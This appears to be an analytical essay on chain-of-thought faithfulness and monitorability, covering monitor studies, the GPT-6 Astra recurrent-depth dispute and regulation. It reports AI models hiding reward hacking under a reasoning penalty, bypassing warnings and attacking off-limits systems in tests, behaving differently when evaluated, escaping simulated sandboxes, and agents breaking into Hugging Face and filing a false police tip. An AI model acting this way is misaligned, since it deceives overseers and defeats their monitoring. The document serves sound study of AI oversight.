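| Mechanistic localizability | Can researchers find a small part of the model that controls the behaviour? | Changing that part changes the behaviour predictably |
| Behavioural monitorability | Can a given kind of monitor detect the behaviour? | The monitor beats a baseline on new cases |

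Localizability is the unfamiliar term. A model's deference to experts, for example, might be spread across the whole network. Researchers looking for a single component responsible for it would then find none, even if the model's written account of its deference was accurate.

Observers also differ in what they can read. Li and colleagues distinguish four "access tiers": the model's activations, the raw chain of thought, a processed version such as a summary, and an explanation written for the user. A hospital that buys a commercial model may get only a summary. Summarising can remove the signs of uncertainty and the reversals that a monitor would use to judge the model's confidence, and it can make the reasoning look tidier than it was.

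Inferring that a model's reasoning is faithful because it is visible can go wrong before anyone runs a test, because the text people read may not be the text the model wrote. Li and colleagues worked only with activations and raw text, so they did not test their warning about summaries. Young's hint tests give it some support, since models mentioned hints far more often in their chains of thought than in their final answers.

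### A jury that had the answers

To test whether faithful reasoning is also monitorable, Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B, an openly available reasoning model, 200 code samples. The model had to say whether each contained a security flaw, what kind it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it.

The researchers first looked for signs that the stated reasoning matched something inside the model. They fed the model's own analyses back to it, recorded its activations, and trained probes to tell whether an analysis contained a particular step, such as identifying a vulnerability. Given one analysis with the step and one without, the probes would pick the right one 84 to 98% of the time, depending on the step. But a simple program given only the words did about as well, so the probes may have detected only that the model was processing text about vulnerabilities. Also, in 170 of the 200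 cases, the text was the explanation that came after the chain of thought, rather than the chain of thought itself.

The better evidence comes from an intervention in which Li and colleagues suppressed the activity pattern the vulnerability probe had relied on and had the model analyse the code again. Its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. That difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only 36 of the 59 pairs had a readable verdict both times. The effect was somewhat clearer in the 27 analyses where the model had originally identified a vulnerability, since it stopped doing so in 13 of them. Li and colleagues call this evidence relevant to faithfulness but say it does not fully validate the reasoning.

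The monitor was a jury of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4.1. Each was given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and the jury rated each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect by majority vote. The last column of this table applies Guan and colleagues' g-mean² score to the jury's published verdicts, counting partially correct and incorrect analyses as flawed.

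| Model that wrote the analyses | Cases | Jury's accuracy | Accuracy of always saying "correct" | Jury's g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 59 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| QwQ-32B | 54 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The jury was less accurate than a rule that gives every analysis the most common label. On g-mean², it beat both guessing, which scores at most 0.25, and the rule that labels every analysis "correct", which scores 0. For DeepSeek-14B, the jury marked down 25 of the 28 flawed analyses but also 17 of the 31 sound ones, so its g-mean² is 25/28 × 14/31, or 0.40. The jury could detect flaws but not judge their severity. Of the 34 analyses that people had judged incorrect across the three models, the jury called only 4 incorrect.

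The test was also harder than normal use, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose a set in which monitor errors were overrepresented. When they replaced two of the jurors with models from Anthropic and Google, the jury beat the baseline at separating correct analyses from the rest, for both models they report. That comparison was exploratory, and the Google model returned a usable vote in fewer than a third of the cases.

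In one example, DeepSeek-14B claimed that hidden "null" characters in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory, because the function that measures the text stops at the first null. But the functions that copy the text stop there too, so there is no overflow. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, and two human experts rejected it.

The jury had all the information it needed, so unfaithful reasoning can't explain its mistake. This shows that a monitor's failure is poor evidence of unfaithfulness, but showing that a monitor can fail even when reasoning is faithful would take stronger evidence that this model's reasoning was faithful. The jury was also judging whether an argument was sound, and a faithful account of a bad argument is no easier to fault than an unfaithful one.

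Li and colleagues expect GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out after they submitted the paper, to score better than their jury. But once a monitor may be more expert than the people checking it, its agreement with human labels no longer shows that it is right. Researchers would need another test, such as running the supposed attack to see whether it works.

### A monitor that could have ignored the reasoning

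The other study starts from a monitor that succeeds. Li and colleagues took 398 multiple-choice questions and added a sentence to each saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. DeepSeek-14B gave that wrong answer 112 times. In 48 of those cases it had answered correctly without the hint, so the hint probably changed its answer.

GPT-5.4 then read 22 cases, half of them changed by the hint, and classified all 22 correctly. With so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 85%. More importantly, the monitor had the answer key. Every changed case ended in the professor's answer and every unchanged one in the right answer, so a rule based only on the final answer would also have classified all 22 correctly. The monitor may have used the reasoning, but this result doesn't show whether it did.

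A fairer test would compare a monitor that reads the reasoning with one that doesn't. OpenAI did this for cheating on programming tasks in *CoT Monitoring* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues, and found that reading the chain of thought helped a great deal. Guan and colleagues later found the same more widely. Unlike the 22 cases, these comparisons provide evidence that the text itself was useful.

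Li and colleagues then tried to find where in the model the professor's opinion took effect. They used activation patching, copying activations from the run without the hint into the run with it. If *m* is how strongly the model favours the right answer over the hinted one, the share of the hint's effect that a patch undoes is

*R* = (*m*_patched − *m*_hinted) / (*m*_clean − *m*_hinted)

Suppose *m* is 4 without the hint, −2 with it, and 1 after patching. Then *R* is 3/6, so the patch undid half of the hint's effect. A component that carries the hint's influence should have a high *R* when the hint changed the answer and a lower one when it didn't.

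None of seven versions of this test found such a component. A search over many positions in the model found some promising ones, but the results did not generalize to cases outside the search. The mechanism might be spread out, or the methods might be too weak to find it. Neither possibility shows that the written reasoning was false.

About 73% of the chains of thought in the selected cases mentioned the professor, but a model can mention an opinion without accurately reporting how much it mattered. So although the monitor made no mistakes, the reasoning has not been shown to be faithful.

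The last step of the argument, from a usable monitor to an overseen system, is mostly organisational, because somebody has to run the monitor on the systems in use and act on what it flags. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* reports that the company has built monitors into AI agents it uses internally and is still improving their quality and coverage. The company is also preparing for a time when chains of thought are no longer monitorable. It would then expect to rely on "AI control", which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm. An outsider could not tell from a high monitorability score how much of this work was finished.

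### The penalty that taught a model to stop mentioning shortcuts

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case Google found in which a score based on what a model writes would have been misleading. During training, a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

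The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

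Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some number of attempts at the start, and that shortcuts increased in line with those features.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Cheating increased under the penalty, and hidden cheating roughly quadrupled. Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that the penalty had removed most of the cheating.

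A hint-style test of faithfulness would have worked better than the word count. It measures how often the model mentions a shortcut that researchers already know it took, and that rate fell from 89% to 64%. Both measures count mentions, but the faithfulness test also requires someone to examine the solutions. The word count would be safe to use alone only if the link between writing about shortcuts and taking them stayed the same, and the penalty changed that link.

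This was one small training run, and Google did not use it to build any model it released. The explanation is more convincing because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparison run where the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever applied the penalty. The result also agrees with what Baker and colleagues found in 2025, when they penalised such reasoning on purpose and their models hid their intentions but kept cheating. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

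### Similar citations, different conclusions

Four papers from 2026, counting the conference version of *Monitoring Monitorability*, define the two terms fairly similarly, so incompatible definitions probably don't explain much of the confusion.

| Paper | Faithfulness | Monitorability | Whose work it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The text reflects the computation that produced the output | A given kind of monitor detects the property better than a baseline | Zaman and Srivastava for faithfulness; its own definition of monitorability |
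| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | The text accurately describes the computation, which they test by seeing whether it helps predict the model | A monitor can recover a property of the behaviour from the text | Jacovi and Goldberg, and Mayne, for faithfulness; Guan and Korbak for monitorability |
| Fu and colleagues | The text reflects the factors that shaped the answer | A monitor can reliably infer the property from the text | Jacovi and Goldberg for faithfulness; Guan for monitorability |
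| Guan and colleagues | Matters only so far as it affects monitoring | A monitor can predict properties of the model's behaviour | Its own tests |

The papers differ more about how the two properties are related. Fu and colleagues write that a chain of thought may help a monitor even if it does not faithfully explain the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite the same work for both terms, but they open by treating faithfulness as a condition for reliable monitoring. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote before chains of thought existed, so their work can't settle this.

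Writers also cite work on one term to support claims about the other. In a post about models that secretly sabotage research, Anthropic warns that reasoning may not be faithful and cites, among others, Korbak and colleagues' paper on monitorability. This is harmless because the paper discusses faithfulness and the citation supports only a warning. Citing a faithfulness result to reassure readers about monitoring would need more care.

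Sometimes the inference is sound. Young's hint test is nearly the same experiment as Lewis-Lim and colleagues' medical test, although Young calls the result faithfulness and they call it monitorability. A low score on Young's test is therefore decent evidence that a monitor would miss hints of that kind, but it doesn't show how often the monitor would raise a false alarm.

An exact definition also makes mistakes easier to find. Guan and colleagues' score adjusts for hinted answers that the model would have given without the hint. Fu and colleagues proved that the adjusted score is only the highest detection rate consistent with the data, and they worked out the lowest. Let *t* be the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags and *R* the smallest share that the hint can have caused. The monitor's detection rate for answers that the hint caused is then between max(0, (*t* + *R* − 1) /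 *R*) and min(1, *t* / *R*).

If both *t* and *R* are 0.6, the rate could be anywhere from a third to 100%. It is 100% if the monitor flagged exactly the 60% of answers that the hint caused. It is a third if the monitor flagged all of the other 40%, because its remaining flags then cover only 20 of those 60 percentage points.

The choice between the upper and lower limits can change a conclusion. When Fu and colleagues tested a small model after one kind of training, its score on one task rose by 12.45 points using the upper limit and fell by 6.22 points using the lower one. In October 2026 Guan and colleagues published equivalent limits, which Fu and colleagues had derived independently. The two groups could find the same weakness because both were working from the same formula, and they could not have found it using "monitorability" in its loose sense.

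### Should researchers split the terms?

One remedy is to give each property its own name, as Li and colleagues do. Their names would stop a paper from concluding that reasoning is faithful because it is readable. Separate names also help researchers work on the right problem. If a monitor fails because it doesn't understand computer security, making the model write longer explanations will not help much.

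The drawback of splitting the terms is more vocabulary, some of it as troublesome as the old. "Mechanistic faithfulness", for example, contains a word that interpretability researchers have used in at least four senses. More names also make it easier to give the same thing two names, as may already have happened with hint tests. And a new name doesn't establish a test's construct validity. Li and colleagues define monitorability as beating a baseline, but their own jury passes or fails depending on whether the metric is accuracy or g-mean². Splitting the terms is worthwhile where researchers have separate tests that give different results, as they do for predicting a model and for detecting a hint, but less useful where they have a distinction without such tests.

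### Should each claim carry a statement of its evidence?

Li and colleagues' main proposal is a "licensing statement" (unrelated to legal permission), which records the property claimed, the material examined, and each link needed to get from the evidence to the claim. Authors mark each link as supported, unsupported or assumed, and say how someone could test the assumed ones. A conclusion is licensed if every link is supported, not licensed if any is unsupported, and conditionally licensed if some are assumed and none is unsupported.

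In their example, a university wants to know whether DeepSeek-14B, used as a tutor, defers to false claims of authority. The evidence comes from the study with the Stanford professor.

| Link | Status | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's computation to its written reasoning | Tested, unsupported | The university should not show students the reasoning as an account of how the tutor reached its answer |
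| From the reasoning to the answer | Assumed | It may treat the answer as based on the reasoning, on condition that someone tests this |
| From the reasoning and answer to the monitor's verdict | Tested, supported | It may use the monitor to flag swayed answers in cases like those tested |

This resembles the evidence codes in the Gene Ontology. It also takes little effort, since careful researchers already know what to write. In Google's case, anyone claiming that the penalty had reduced cheating would have had to list a link from fewer mentions to fewer shortcuts. Writing "assumed" next to that link might have prompted someone to look at the solutions.

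The rules reward developers for not testing, though, because "unsupported" covers inconclusive tests as well as negative ones. A developer who tests faithfulness and gets an unclear result must mark the conclusion "not licensed", while one who never tests can mark the same conclusion "conditionally licensed". A separate category for inconclusive results would remove most of the problem.

A tick can also hide a weak test. The third link counts as supported even though the monitor had the answer key, which no monitor would have in ordinary use. The full statement includes this detail, but a busy reader may see only the word "licensed". Independent curators assign the Gene Ontology's codes, which include no such verdicts. Under Li and colleagues' template, authors assess their own claims, so a regulator would still want someone else to check them.

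### Should the terms stay loose for now?

The argument for waiting to define faithfulness is that the tests for it are new. Existing tests often disagree with each other, and several do worse than chance when researchers know the right answer. If the field fixed its definition now, it would probably choose whatever is easiest to count, such as mentions of a planted hint. Models may also change, and a definition that requires written reasoning would be of little use for one that reasons mostly in its activations. Rheinberger made a similar argument about "gene". Li and colleagues partly agree, and their standard deliberately leaves open which properties there are and how to define them.

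The comparison with genetics is limited because Morgan's group could rely on exact breeding experiments. People also now use "faithfulness" and "monitorability" to argue that a model is safe enough to release, and at that point readers need to understand a claim the same way. Loose terms are fine for choosing what to study next, but for a release decision it is better to name the test than to rely on either word. "The monitor read the raw chain of thought and caught 8 of 10 planted hints, with 999 false alarms in 9,990 other cases" is clumsy, but a hospital could act on it without first settling what monitorability means.

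## The GPT-6 Astra dispute: what the shared term settled

In September 2026, people who had jointly asked AI companies to protect the monitorability of their models argued about whether OpenAI had given up some of it. The argument started with a press report that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that can save computation but also lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

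### Going through the same layers again

An ordinary transformer passes its activations through each of its layers once and then writes a token. A looped transformer passes them through some layers several times first. Another name for this is recurrent depth, where depth means how many layers of calculation the model performs in a row before writing a token.

A hypothetical 40-layer model that runs its middle 20 layers three times performs 20 + 3 × 20 = 80 layers of calculation per token, but its developer has to store only 40. Looping doubles the computation per token, so it saves money only if the model writes much less or if a small looped model can replace a larger one. If the looped version needs 300 tokens for a problem that used to take 1,000, it performs 300 × 80 = 24,000 layers of calculation instead of 40,000. Kahn (2026) points out in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may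 be a dangerous step* that such savings are valuable because many businesses complain about what the most advanced models cost to run.

Safety researchers worry about the reasoning that a looped model no longer writes down. Korbak and colleagues argued that long reasoning has to appear in the text because an ordinary transformer has no other way to send later results back to earlier layers, but looping provides another way. In the invented example, a plan that took 60 dependent steps would have to pass through the ordinary model's text, while the looped model would need text only for plans longer than 80 steps. A few extra loops therefore weaken the argument, and it would not apply at all to a model that could loop without limit.

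### Six days in September

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, citing an anonymous source who knew about the model's development. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim recounts. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company appeared to have violated "one of the few redlines" in the industry.

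Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that Astra used recurrent depth, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. He also expected monitoring to get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

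OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and published its *Safety overview* (2026) the same day. One of the overview's seven things to know about the launch is that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", the model before it. According to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI also confirmed that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but said it had not intended this.

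Three days after the release, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better initial training lets them do more without writing out any reasoning.

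Pachocki and Greenblatt had co-written the 2025 position paper, as had Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who was also alarmed by the report about Astra. By the end of the week, both sides agreed that Astra was harder to monitor through its chain of thought. They still disagreed about how much that mattered, what had caused it, and whether OpenAI should have accepted it.

### How large was the loss?

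In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI defines monitorability as the extent to which monitoring systems can be expected to detect misaligned or otherwise undesirable behaviour. OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' tests with three monitors that had access to different information, and also measured the two abilities that make a model harder to monitor.

| Measure | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
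| Monitor reads only the chain of thought | Worse at most lengths of reasoning |
| Monitor reads only actions and outputs | Better |
| Monitor reads everything | Worse at most lengths of output |
| Control over the chain of thought, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | Follows instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, up from 16.1% |
| Ability to solve problems without written reasoning | Much greater |

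Whether Astra's "monitorability" had fallen depends on which of the first three rows one looks at. The third row is probably the most relevant to OpenAI's safeguards, because its production monitor reads everything.

The size of the fall in the first row depends on how the models are compared. At the same effort setting, Astra does much worse than its predecessor because it writes much shorter chains of thought, and sometimes almost none. When the researchers compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap narrowed, and on several tests it mostly closed once the reasoning was long. Comparing at the same effort setting is better for a customer, who chooses a setting and gets whatever reasoning comes with it, while comparing at similar length is better for a researcher who wants to know whether Astra's text has become less informative or just shorter.

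Mostly there was less reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues had found something similar in small models, where how much training shortened the reasoning predicted the loss of monitorability on medical questions.

Two tests showed a loss even when the reasoning was long. In one, the researchers added a patient's opinion to a medical question. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion, much like the clinical argument for cyproheptadine. Yet Astra's final answers mentioned the added material more often than its predecessor's did. This would have helped a doctor who saw only the reply, even though a monitor that read only the reasoning would have been worse off than with the predecessor.

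Some of the improvement in the second row is not good news. On a test in which models pursued a hidden harmful goal, Astra's actions were easier to catch because it was worse at hiding the violation, though OpenAI says Astra's intent to hide it was no lower. OpenAI attributes the better scores on two other tests to the monitor's mistakes about the older model.

### Was the design to blame?

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That control grew mainly during reinforcement learning. This increase had not happened with earlier models, and the company was still investigating why.

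This covers only one of the two abilities. Looping would be more likely to affect the other, solving problems without written reasoning, because it gives the model more calculation before each token. OpenAI's November study found that some design changes improve this ability, but its summary does not say whether recurrent depth was one of them. According to the system card, the two abilities rose together in Astra, so a cause of one might also affect the other.

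None of this shows that looping caused the loss. Better initial training could also have caused it, and the site Sify reports that Raschka, a commentator on the technique, thinks the connection between looping and Astra's hidden reasoning is much weaker than some headlines suggested. OpenAI could settle the question by training two models that are identical except that only one has loops, and running the same monitorability tests on both. This would be very expensive for models of Astra's size, but smaller versions would be informative.

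### Two words that divided the argument

Depth is a quantity, so Pachocki could use it to present Astra's design as a modest change. If Astra could perform at most twice as many layers of calculation per token as GPT-4, a 2023 model, it would still have to write down much of any long piece of reasoning. This is a good answer to the question Korbak and colleagues raised, because their argument depends on how many steps a model can take without writing them down. The answer was hard to check because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's design.

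The depth figure was less useful for judging what Astra could do without writing out its reasoning. In AISI's tests, Astra silently solved problems that would take a strong student nearly seven times as long as the hardest problems any earlier model had solved that way. The comparison is inexact, because the depth figure compares Astra with GPT-4 while AISI compared it with later models, and because the time a person needs doesn't measure a model's computation. But if both figures are right, a model can become much better at silent reasoning without becoming much deeper, presumably by making better use of each layer. Limiting depth would then be a weak safeguard.

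Many critics' objections did not depend on the amount of depth. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If OpenAI made looping respectable, other companies might copy it and add more loops, until nobody could read their models' reasoning. "A factor of two" will not reassure someone with that worry, because the next company can also describe its increase as small.

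"Neuralese" means reasoning that a model does in its activations, in a form that people cannot reliably read. Safety researchers had used the word for a future they wanted to avoid. OpenAI could deny that Astra was a neuralese model, since Astra still wrote chains of thought in English, while critics could say that it was a step towards neuralese. Both statements could be true, and nobody could show that either was wrong, because the word has no agreed threshold, such as a number of loops or a share of reasoning done silently.

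The term "neuralese" worked better as a warning to the public. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) used it to explain the story to general readers in a few lines, but people could easily conclude that OpenAI had already built what researchers feared. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary highly critical of Astra's monitorability, also notes that some people read too much into the report about recurrent depth.

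"Depth" was the better word for exchange between the two sides by the test for a trading zone, because one side could calculate something from the other's claim and find that the claim was mistaken. But depth measured only part of what the critics cared about.

### What the signatories had agreed to

The shared term settled two things. OpenAI treated the loss of monitorability as bad news and reported it on the day of release. Without the term, OpenAI might have said that the model reasoned more concisely, which would have sounded like an improvement. The published tests also gave critics better evidence to argue about than an anonymous source's account.

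The signatories shared the term but had not agreed on a limit. The 2025 paper even allowed companies to trade a little monitorability for much better alignment. Adler's "redline" was therefore stricter than anything the signatories had put in writing. Some of them may well have believed in such a line, but a paper by so many people from competing organisations was unlikely to contain one.

OpenAI makes a defence that the paper allowed, arguing that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor and that alignment protects people more than monitoring does. The evidence for better alignment is substantial, but some of it depends on how easily the model can be monitored, which had declined. For example, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models and had a monitor look for serious misbehaviour. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and the older model 73 times. OpenAI says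 it determined misalignment by judging the chain of thought. If the monitor was a little less than half as likely to notice serious misbehaviour in Astra, that could explain the whole difference.

Other tests measured what the models did, so their results don't depend on a readable chain of thought, and they show large improvements. When OpenAI planted an off-limits system near an extremely hard hacking task, the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked it in 55.4% of runs at the highest effort setting, and Astra never did. When the models met a warning or were denied access, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

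The test results could still be misleading if Astra behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra before release, found statements in Astra's reasoning that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this, and because it had only a few days to test the model, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

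OpenAI promised not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. Until OpenAI specifies the limit and how it will measure degradation, outsiders can't tell whether a future model has crossed it. They also can't easily check, because the company hides raw chains of thought from users. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hides them mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to make it look good, and secondarily to stop competitors from training on it.

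### When a regulator asks for the score

The 2025 paper could only request reporting. Constantin reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns that request into a filing to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, so they have a strong reason to file. A press summary is weak evidence of what the filing must contain, and those details matter a great deal for this term.

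If a regulator asked only whether a new model was less monitorable than the last one, a company with Astra's results could answer yes by citing the chain of thought or no by citing the actions, and give real data for either answer. OpenAI published both sets of results, but a company with more to hide might not. The regulator would do better to ask for results from all three monitors, on the same tests used for the previous model, both at the settings customers use and at matched lengths of reasoning.

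A duty also changes what happens when researchers find a mistake. When Guan and colleagues corrected the false drop in their score, other researchers adopted the correction. If a company had already filed the old score, the correction would raise the question of whether it had misinformed the regulator. Its lawyers might then prefer an old test with known flaws to a better one that could change again next year.

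A legal duty to report a score also changes the relationship between the groups. Researchers share scores because they want each other's results, but a company under a legal duty has to take part even if it gets nothing back. That is closer to what Collins, Evans and Gorman call an enforced trading zone. Star warned that regulators tend to turn the loose and strict versions of a shared thing into one standard. Some of that would be welcome for monitorability, since a loose definition lets each company choose its own evidence. But a standard based on written reasoning could quickly become obsolete if models did more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the regulator would have to revise it often.

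Even a well-designed filing would not stop the decline, because a company whose only duty is to report can submit a worse score every year and still comply.

### A wider decline, and who answers for it

The AISI findings of December 2026 suggest that the problem is not confined to Astra. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. The latest model the institute tested, which it calls only DERWENT, escaped undetected from the weakest simulated sandbox in 32% of its attempts, a lower rate than Claude Mythos 5.2's but more than double that of earlier models. A decline at several companies partly supports Pachocki's view that monitoring is getting harder for reasons other than architecture, although Astra's design may also have contributed.

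The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when somebody is monitoring them. In 96% of runs in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. A monitorability score from such a test may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself, and expects that monitors which rely only on actions or written reasoning may catch fewer kinds of misbehaviour reliably in future.

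The institute did not disclose who made DERWENT, so customers can't use the DERWENT result to choose a model, and the public can't ask the developer to explain it. The result is still useful for measuring a trend.

In *Suspicious Minds*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They begin with incidents from that summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that this reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

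A court can order a company to pay compensation for the damage its agent causes without knowing what the agent was thinking, much as it can hold an owner responsible for a dog that bites. But an investigator who wants to prevent the next false police tip needs to know whether the agent misunderstood its task or meant to deceive, and the tip itself may look the same in both cases. OpenAI says more generally that an honest mistake can be hard to tell from a deliberate one without the chain of thought.
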